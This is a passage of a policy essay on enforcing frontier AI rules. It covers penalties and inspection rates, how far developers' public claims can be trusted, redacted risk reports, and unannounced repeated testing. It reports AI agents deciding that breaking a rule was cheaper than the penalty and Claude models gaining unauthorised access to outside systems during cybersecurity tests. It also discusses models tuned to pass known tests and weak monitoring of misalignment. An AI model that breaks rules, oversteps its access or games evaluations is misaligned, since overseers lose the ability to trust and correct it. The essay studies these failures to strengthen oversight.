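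Judges have long believed that certainty deters more than severity. Becker showed that, in this model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. But a company can respond more to certainty without liking risk if being caught also means losing the gain. The developer with $500 million to gain faces a $900 million fine, inspections that work half the time, and an inspection rate of 0.6. Its expected loss from getting caught is 0.3 × $1,400 million, or $420 million, so it evades. If the inspection rate goes up by a fifth, the expected loss becomes $504 million and it complies. If the fine goes up by a fifth instead, the expected loss is only $474 million and it still evades. More inspections have the larger effect because they make the developer more likely to lose the gain as well as pay the fine.

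The early evidence came from ordinary crime. Becker cites two studies from the 1960s that compared American states on seven serious crimes, including murder, robbery and car theft. States with higher conviction rates or longer sentences had fewer of these crimes, and conviction rates usually had the larger effect. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Becker warned that the conviction figures contained large errors, and states differ in many ways besides how they punish people.

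Pollution is a closer comparison, because the offenders are companies and a regulator can measure what comes out of the pipe. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) studied wastewater from American chemical plants with permits under the Clean Water Act. It measured certainty and severity from the sanctions that regulators had imposed. When both were high, each reduced pollution, and certainty reduced it more.

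The condition that both were high matters. The working-paper version of the study, *Certainty of Punishment*, allows that a small financial penalty may weaken a company's own willingness to obey, so that over some range more enforcement could reduce compliance. A manager who used to see a discharge limit as an obligation may start to see the fine as the price of exceeding it.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave twelve AI models an environmental regulation and a list of suppliers on which the certified ones cost nearly twice as much as the others. Telling an agent the penalty could lead it to calculate that breaking the rule was cheaper. Compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions, and some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded. The results come from software agents in a simulated purchasing job, so they are weak evidence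 about executives, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume its agents will follow a safety rule just because breaking it carries a fine.

Shimshack and Ward (2018) also studied Clean Water Act enforcement, but asked whom to punish rather than how severely. They found that an additional sanction prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at plants that rarely broke the rules. This was because regulators had to carry out the threat against these plants less often, so the same number of sanctions could support a threat against many more of them, not because these plants feared punishment more. Most regulators instead save harsh treatment for repeat offenders. For frontier AI, this is an argument for penalizing the first violation heavily instead of starting with a warning, especially since the first serious violation may be the one that matters.

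None of these studies involved anything like a frontier developer. Chemical plants report their discharges regularly and have had decades to learn how their regulator behaves, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and almost no enforcement history. We can conclude from the pollution evidence that a regulator shouldn't rely on large fines with few checks, but we can't use it to work out how large a fine for skipping a safety test should be.

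### Where the calculation breaks down

A penalty deters only as far as the regulator can collect it. If a start-up has $300 million, a $900 million fine deters it no more than a $300 million fine would, and with inspections that work half the time, the required inspection rate rises from 0.71 to 1.25. Investors who can lose no more than they put in have even less reason to worry about the rest of the fine. The regulator could require insurance or a deposit before training begins, or use penalties that don't depend on the developer's funds, such as keeping the model off the market. Collecting from a state is harder still, and depends on what other states are willing to do to it.

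The calculation also fails if the evader thinks the gain is decisive. A company that expects to dominate the industry after one successful violation may regard any fine as something it can afford later. For states, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks at how mechanisms built into AI chips could support treaties, describes a race in which a state will defect if it values its better chance of winning more than it fears the greater risk of catastrophe. There may be no realistic penalty large enough to change that. But the paper also argues that an agreement can reduce the gain by making it difficult for a cheater to build a large lead before others respond.

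Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the detection probability needed to deter cheating when two countries have agreed to pause frontier development. In invented units, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret breakout that the other country doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. A cheater would therefore gain 0.7 if it succeeds, or lose 1.5 if the other country finds out in time and restarts its own programme. The deterrence condition gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), so a detection probability of about 32% is enough.

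At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that attempts a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That minimum assumes a rational cheater with exactly these payoffs, and it doesn't measure how well the other country is protected if the assumption is wrong. When a violation could cause harm that no fine undoes, a regulator should set the detection probability by how often it can tolerate a successful violation. To keep the success rate below 10%, Gan's countries would need about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone requires, which is more than they would agree to fund. Even at the highest level either would accept, a breakout would still succeed about half the time.

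Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. In Gan's example, at the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing capacity keeps growing, so two years later it would need less than six months. The required monitoring roughly doubles over that period, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. These dates depend entirely on assumed payoffs and costs, and Gan doesn't present them as forecasts. But the mechanism seems right, so an inspection rate that is sufficient when a treaty begins can become insufficient as computing capacity grows.

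Deterrence depends on how likely a developer thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a regulator sets its inspection rate at 0.71 because its inspections detect evasion half the time, but the developer thinks they detect it 30% of the time. The developer then expects to lose about $300 million from getting caught, so it evades, and the regulator catches it only about a third of the time. An overestimate would help the regulator, but only until a few developers evaded undetected and told others.

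These beliefs are hard to observe. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) gave environmental managers hypothetical enforcement scenarios and asked how they would respond. In a larger experiment, described in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Uruguay's tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms with truthful information about matters such as their chance of an audit and the penalty rate. A survey then measured what the firms believed. There are too few frontier developers for a safety regulator to run a useful randomised trial. But it could ask each developer's compliance staff how likely they think a violation is to be detected, preferably through someone who doesn't work for the regulator. If their estimates are too low, it could publish the results of its planted-violation trials.

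## Deciding when a public assertion is enough

Inspectors need records to catch violations, but the most useful records are often the ones developers least want to share. Training logs contain methods that a rival could copy, and a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Enforcement would be much easier if regulators could rely on developers' public statements. They can for some claims, but these tend not to be the most important ones.

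### Five levels of evidence

The weakest evidence is a bare assertion, such as a blog post in which the company says it tested Model M for biological risk before releasing it. An attestation is an assertion that a named person or body formally vouches for, knowing that a court or regulator can punish them if it is false. If the head of safety signs the results for Model M, the company reveals no more confidential information than it did in the blog post, but the head of safety now has a personal reason to read the results before signing.

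With outside confirmation, someone independent checks the claim. A university group might buy access to Model M, repeat the published test and report whether it gets a similar result. The company reveals little, because the group sees only what any customer could see. With confidential disclosure, a regulator or auditor sees the evidence itself, such as transcripts and grading sheets, and agrees to keep it secret. A privacy-preserving proof is a technical method that shows a claim is true without revealing the secrets behind it. It might show that a company sells the same weights it tested, without letting anybody read them.

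| Level | What outsiders get | Cost in secrecy | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | A sentence | Almost none | The speaker's honesty and knowledge |
| Attestation | A sentence and a name | Almost none | That the signatory checked and fears punishment |
| Outside confirmation | A verdict from someone who tested what they could reach | Low | That the rest resembles the part they reached |
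| Confidential disclosure | A verdict from someone who saw the records | High, since any reader can leak them | The reader's judgement, and that the records are complete |
| Privacy-preserving proof | A technical check | Very low, if the method works | That the proof covers the claim people care about |

Privacy-preserving proofs suit narrow facts about weights and computation, but they can't settle whether a company judged a risk sensibly. Someone has to read the evidence to decide that. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

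### Why a regulator might settle for less

An assertion protects both kinds of secret, because neither a rival nor a thief learns anything useful from the sentence "we finished the test on 3 March". A company that refuses to say even this much therefore can't plausibly cite trade secrets as the reason.

Regulators can also demand assertions from everyone. The EU's 36 evaluators could not audit every developer in depth, but they could read a signed page from each. The policy researcher Miles Brundage also points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a company takes a commercial risk when it shares information voluntarily, and that this risk shrinks if the law makes its competitors share the same things.

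Finally, an assertion creates a record that someone can later show to be false. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Brundage mentions as a sign of how hard it is to verify claims even about cars, is an example. Volkswagen had formally declared that its diesel cars met American limits, so when outside testers measured much higher emissions on the road, prosecutors could use those declarations against it.

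How much would outsiders need to know before they could relax? Brundage wants them to have high confidence in four things:

- The developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, or enable one through misuse or lax security.
- Its statements about testing for risks and reducing them are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate.
- It isn't planning to harm others, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to act.

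Completeness requires more than accuracy, because a company can mislead people with statements that are all true. Anthropic began deploying models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on the company's chats with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August. Until then, someone who read that its models had the filters had no way to know that they had not covered 133 million conversations.

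### What talk can convey when lying is free

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make, binds nobody and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

Suppose a model's safety is a number s between 0 and 1, which only the developer knows. The regulator initially considers every value equally likely. It hears the developer's report and then decides how freely the model may circulate, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants this freedom to equal s, while the developer wants somewhat more, s + b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted.

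An exact report doesn't work. If the regulator believed every number it heard, a developer with s = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6, and the regulator would learn to discount such reports. A vaguer report can survive, however. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at c. The regulator then chooses the middle of the range it has heard, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A developer exactly at the boundary must have no preference between the two, so the outcome it wants has to lie halfway between them:

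c + b = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2

Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the regulator grants a freedom of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer at 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "high" would get it 0.65, far more freedom than it wants for such a risky model, so it truthfully says "low".

When b is 0.02, the developer can credibly use up to five grades. At b = 0.1 it can use only two, and once b reaches 0.25 the regulator can learn nothing. So a developer that shares most of the regulator's fear of an accident can tell it something useful without verification. A developer can't do this if it wants to release its model whatever the value of s, because it would say "high" in every case. A close race with a rival pushes developers towards wanting release regardless of s, when the regulator most needs information from them.

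### When silence is bad news

Cheap talk assumes that a speaker can say anything. Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) studied sellers who can keep quiet but can't lie, and reached a much more hopeful conclusion, now known as unravelling.

Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Customers know the four scores but not which developer has which, and they value each silent developer at the average for the silent group. If nobody publishes, that average is 60, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing its score. The average of the other three is 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average then drops to 40, and the developer with 50 publishes. Customers can now infer that the remaining developer scored 30, so all four scores are known without any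 law requiring disclosure.

The argument fails if customers can't check the scores. The developer with a score of 30 then announces 90, and so does everyone else. Customers learn nothing from these announcements, so they go back to assuming a score of 60. Silence also no longer suggests a low score, since even the developer with the best score gains nothing by announcing it.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the developer. Suppose publishing a score means revealing methods, which hurts a developer as much as losing 15 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, because 75 is better than the 60 it would get by staying silent. So does the developer with 70, because 55 is better than 50. But the developer with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 35 and silence gives it 40. Customers then can't tell the mediocre developer from the bad one, because a developer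 may be silent only to protect its methods.

When customers don't know whether a developer has run the test, they also can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad score or no score. A regulator can address this by requiring every developer to run the test, and it can make disclosure easier by asking for a short answer instead of the full results. Silence then becomes suspicious again, but only if giving a false answer is risky for the developer.

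### Four conditions

A lie is a form of evasion, so the deterrence condition applies to it. If a lie is worth $500 million, which the liar keeps, and the penalty is $900 million, honesty pays as long as the chance of exposure is at least 500/900, or about 56%. Whether a real assertion reaches such a figure, and whether exposure would help anyone by then, comes down to four conditions:

1. Outsiders could expose a lie.
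2. Someone can punish the speaker.
3. Several insiders know the truth.
4. A lie would surface before serious harm.

Outsiders can expose a false claim only if it is precise enough to disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says AI companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of their models are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, concludes that outsiders should focus on producing evidence before they worry about verifying claims. That seems right for broad safety claims, but a regulator can still require precise claims where the facts are simple.

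Punishment needs a speaker within someone's reach and a law against the false statement.

Insiders can report a lie, which is why Brundage proposes rewards for people anywhere in the world who expose false claims. If each insider has an independent 5% chance of reporting the lie, three insiders will expose it about 14% of the time and twenty will expose it about 64% of the time, which is enough to deter the $500 million lie. The real figure for twenty is probably lower, since colleagues often have the same loyalties and stock options.

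The other reason is that the company may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the count was too low. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but its search had missed a set. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The count was corrected because the company had to hand the material to someone else. Neither a fine nor a reward for informants would have corrected it, because apparently nobody at the company knew of the fourth incident when it published the first count.

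The last condition is that a lie must be exposed soon enough for exposure to be useful. Volkswagen's cars had been on American roads for about six years before the company admitted cheating. A regulator can accept such a delay if it can make the company repair the damage afterwards. If the lie concerns a model that could help someone make a pathogen, exposure after six years may be useless.

### Four claims put to the test

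| Claim | Could outsiders expose a lie? | Can someone punish the speaker? | Do several insiders know? | Would a lie surface in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test before release" | Yes, if the records survive | Yes, if the law covers the statement | Yes | Usually |
| "We have hidden no large training run" | Sometimes, from chips and power use | A company, yes; a state, hardly | Usually | Not reliably |
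| "Our weights are secure against theft" | Rarely | Only if the claim is specific | Few, and they may be wrong | Probably not |
| "Our model is safe" | Not before something goes wrong | Hardly, since an honest mistake isn't a lie | Nobody knows | No |

A company's signed statement that it ran a test is good evidence that it did. The people who ran the test know whether it happened, an auditor can ask for the transcripts, and the company would be risking a lot by lying to avoid a few weeks of work. The statement has to name the test, the version of the model and the dates. Otherwise, the company could run an easier test on an earlier version and still be telling the truth. The statement doesn't show that the test was any good, or that the model behaved normally during it.

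A denial that any large training run is hidden is harder to rely on, because the company's own records can never prove it, although one discovery can refute it. A company that trains a frontier model in secret must keep many engineers quiet, as well as its chip and electricity suppliers. But fewer people are involved as training becomes more efficient, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that the number is falling quickly. A state can also isolate its engineers and has little to fear from a fine. A regulator should therefore ask for the denial, mainly to have it on record, and then search for hidden runs as thoroughly as it would without one.

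For governments and militaries, Brundage doubts that assurances about individual projects will be enough while large secret projects remain possible, and so also wants effective controls on computing power. Rivals could also share information in small steps, each disclosing more as the other does. Brundage suggests a trial run modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

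"Our weights are secure" fails for a different reason. The company may sincerely believe it and be wrong, because a thief who copies files leaves the originals in place and has every reason to keep quiet. Publishing the details outsiders would need to judge the claim would also make the weights less secure. A regulator should treat the public statement as a promise and get its evidence through confidential disclosure and by paying skilled people to attempt a break-in. The narrower claim "we know of no theft in the past year" does work as an attestation because insiders know whether it is true, although it is reassuring only if the company has been looking for theft.

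No level of evidence is enough for the bare claim that a model is safe, because nobody knows enough about a model's safety to be lying when they assert it. The claim has to be broken into smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, by dividing the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and an outsider with enough access could at least look for evidence against it. Another is that the company's list of possible dangers is sufficient, which is a judgement about dangers nobody has thought of.

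### What the public version left out

Anthropic publishes these reports with some passages removed but lets outside reviewers see more, so reviewers can assess how much the missing passages matter. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low.

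The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

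A reader of the public version would therefore have come away with roughly the right rating but too high an opinion of the monitoring. That overestimate is serious if the risk was low because the models weren't yet capable of great harm, since the public will then depend more on monitoring with each new model.

The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's document and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they could find gaps in the company's argument but couldn't check it against the underlying logs. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some points of method after its comments. But a company with a veto can allow favourable reviews and block the others, so readers can't conclude anything from the absence of unfavourable ones.

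METR had better terms for its next assessment, which concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact any information that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR used this right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may well be genuine, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one.

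Anthropic's public wording about how much AI had sped up its research was accurate but not very informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. The public version said that AI had sped up research markedly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

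Redaction hasn't always mattered this much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Regulators should require such a statement in every review, because it reveals no company secrets and helps readers judge how far they can trust the published evidence.

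Cotra would go further and have outside investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists who don't profit from faster progress could argue about the standards, and readers could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The November assessment is a hard case for this position, since the most informative evidence was apparently also what a rival would most want. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check the first one's judgement, even if the public can't.

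### Secret rules for reviewing models

Governments can also withhold too much. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

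The officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers could ask the government whether a model was covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. Developers could then help the government choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, which reported this on the day they were due to brief companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish them. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework.

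On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen, which usually wants more regulation. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help the large ones capture their regulator. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write rules for frontier AI and needed to know what the administration was already doing.

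The groups also warned that the framework could let the government deny the public access to a model. This overstates the framework's formal powers, since joining is voluntary and the order creates no licensing requirement. But a developer that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse an official's request to delay a release, and outsiders can't judge how much pressure there is without knowing what the framework lets officials ask for.

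Secrecy also undermines the assertions companies could make about the framework. Suppose a developer announces that its model has been through federal review. The announcement may be true, and several officials would know if it weren't. But readers don't know whether the review took a day or a month, what result would have counted as bad, or whether the developer would have had to act on a bad result.

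The government has good reasons to classify the test questions, since developers could otherwise train on them and attackers could learn which techniques the government fears. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. Without revealing any questions, the government could publish who may apply, how long a review lasts, what officials may do with a model while they have it, and how a developer can dispute a decision. It could also publish how many models it has reviewed and how many it had concerns about, unless so few developers take part that the totals would identify them.

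## Testing models repeatedly and without warning

Passing one safety test before release doesn't establish that the model people use is safe. Developers keep changing their products by training the model further, rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, adjusting the filters that screen its answers, or connecting it to new tools. Any of these changes can alter how it behaves, so a truthful statement that a model passed its tests on 3 March may, by June, describe a version that nobody uses any more. The developer may also have tested a different version from the one it sold. And a developer that knows roughly what a test contains can tune a model to score well on it without making the model any safer in ordinary use.

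### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

American regulators used to test diesel cars on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, following a fixed schedule of speeds. A team at West Virginia University instead put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the results with the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that two of the cars were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW.

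| Car | Laboratory (g/km) | Road, average for each route (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| BMW | Not measured | 0.05 to 0.41 |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, Thompson and colleagues measured emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit from the first car and 5 to 20 times from the second. Faulty instruments don't explain the gap, because the portable and laboratory equipment gave results within about a fifth of each other when the team tested one of the Volkswagens with both at once. The engines were also warm during the road tests, which normally lowers emissions.

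The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the cars contained software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it lasted. Repeating the same test therefore could not reveal the cheating. The laboratory ran it twice on one Volkswagen and three times on the other, and got similar results each time. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the EPA also ran surveillance tests on a few dozen vehicles a year, some of them chosen at random, but these found nothing either. Testing different cars did not help because the agency did not vary its test methods enough.

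The road results didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and suggested engineering explanations, such as a catalyst that was too small. The BMW also emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain route, and regulators had not accused its maker of anything. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and recalled cars, with little improvement. The surprising road test started the inquiry, but regulators needed the power to keep new cars off the market to finish it. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* that Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, sixteen months after regulators had confronted it, and only once they refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

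A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it might now test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. It kept the standard test, added unpredictable ones, and warned that approval might take longer (EPA, 2015). An AI regulator could also use both kinds of test, keeping a fixed one because it is still the easiest way to compare models.

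### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

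LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules and ranked the downloadable version. AINews reported that this version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

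In Meta's defence, it had labelled its entry "Experimental", and the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. An executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. But even without a lie, readers could get a false impression of the model they could download. A safety standard should require the tested and released versions to be the same, or make the developer list every difference between them.

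### Why variety matters more than number

Suppose a regulator runs five tests on a model that violates the standard, and each test has a 0.3 chance of revealing the violation. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 0.83.

Volkswagen's cars show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. Suppose instead that 40% of evaders beat every test of a certain kind, while each test catches the rest half the time. A single test still catches 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of all evaders, so the regulator can't tell from single tests that anything is different. But five tests now catch only

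0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5) = 0.58

and no number of them will ever catch more than 0.6. The regulator would do better to replace one of the five with a test of a different kind. If the new test also catches 30% of evaders, but is as likely to catch those who beat the others as anybody else, the total rises to 0.69. Doubling the number of similar tests to ten raises it only to 0.60. A developer that knows it can beat them all has nothing to fear from more of them, whatever the penalty.

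More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 2% of compliant models, five independent tests flag 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, of them at least once. If 100 out of 1,000 models are in violation, the regulator catches 83 of them and also flags about 86 compliant models, so only about 49% of flagged models are in violation.

| Tests | Violators caught | Compliant models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is in violation |
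|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 30% | 2% | 63% |
| Five independent tests, one alarm is enough | 83% | 9.6% | 49% |
| Five independent tests, two alarms needed | 47% | 0.4% | 93% |
| Five similar tests, one alarm is enough | 58% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Ten similar tests, one alarm is enough | 60% | 18% | 27% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that one model in ten is in violation. If only one in a hundred is, about 8% of alarms from the five independent tests will be correct. If most developers comply, a regulator should therefore expect most of its alarms to be false.

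After an alarm, a regulator can run a second, independent test. If that test also raises an alarm, the chance of a violation rises from 49% to about 94%. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 41%, because a single test misses 70% of violators. So the regulator shouldn't punish anyone after the first alarm or close the case after a clean retest, but should ask for the developer's records.

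### Scores that fall when answers must be consistent

Evaluators can also learn a lot by asking close variants of the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to 18 models six times.

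The usual score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that four answers to each question in a group, sixteen in all, are all right. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5/15, so one slip costs the model two-thirds of the credit for that question. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group.

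On the usual score, the five best models got 96% to 98%. On the stricter one they averaged 85.8%. An intermediate score, which requires four right answers to one question but ignores its variants, shows where the drop comes from:

| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | Four answers to each of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
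| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a question changed the scores very little, because a model that gets a question right once usually gets it right again. Most of the fall in scores came from asking variants of the question. Failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others, so each new version gave the model a nearly fresh chance to fail. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Models got that version wrong 78 times out of 108, and the other three combined 11 times out of 324. An evaluator who used only one of those three would have seen few wrong answers.

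Kelly and colleagues weren't testing safety, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers they recorded came from misreading pictures. They also kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so their failure rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. But rewording questions is also useful in safety tests, and small failure rates matter there too. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks fifty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

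### Knowing which model is under test

Before testing, the developer should register the exact weights it will release, the standing instructions, filters and tools that go with them, and how much reasoning the model does before it answers. On the stricter score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 67.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at a low one. A safety result from the high setting may be a poor guide to a service that runs on the low one.

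A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers noticed and left the older name out. The change wasn't improper, but a less careful evaluator would have published the newer model's results under the older name.

If the developer cooperates, cryptographic checks can verify that a service runs the registered weights. Otherwise, evaluators usually have only black-box access. They can collect answers from the registered model and check whether the public service's answers seem to come from the same model.

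Honest providers also change their settings. *CertClaim* (2026) explains that several existing methods compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so a legitimate change can look like a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid such false accusations by looking at actions instead of text. It gives the model several tools that would do the same job and records which ones it picks. The method detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs tested. But *CertClaim* objects that new standing instructions may also change which tools a model picks.

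A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder still to notice. No single response can reveal this, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, so evaluators need many. If a substitute handles a tenth of requests, 20 requests have a 12% chance of missing it entirely, while 200 will produce about 20 of its answers. To recognise those answers, *API-TAIL* measures how improbable each answer is according to the claimed model. A substitute's answers stand out individually, whereas a change of settings tends to shift all the answers. A regulator using this method would need the claimed model's probabilities, which it would have to get from the developer if the model is closed.

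None of these methods is reliable enough to prove a violation. A mismatch should prompt the regulator to ask what changed, which is much easier to determine if developers must log and date every configuration change.

### Questions, purchases and dates

Evaluators should draw their questions from a large pool that they never publish. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Private questions also become less reliable with use, because a developer can see any test that runs on its servers, so the safest policy is to retire each question after one use. A regulator that tests each developer ten times a year, with 200 new questions each time, then needs 2,000 questions a year, or more if each developer is to get different ones. This is expensive, though evaluators can cut the cost by writing several versions of each question. They should also vary the time of day, language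 and conversation length of their tests.

Evaluators should do some of the testing through accounts they buy as ordinary customers, without telling the developer who they are. They can then put matched questions to the purchased service and to the version the developer supplied for official testing. The law may have to explicitly allow undisclosed accounts, since a company's terms of service might not.

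Suppose the official version gives unsafe answers to 8 of 400 questions (2%), and the purchased version gives them to 24 of 400 different but equally difficult questions (6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 questions each, the same percentages would give an interval of about −4 to 12 points, which is too wide for the regulator to tell whether the versions differ.

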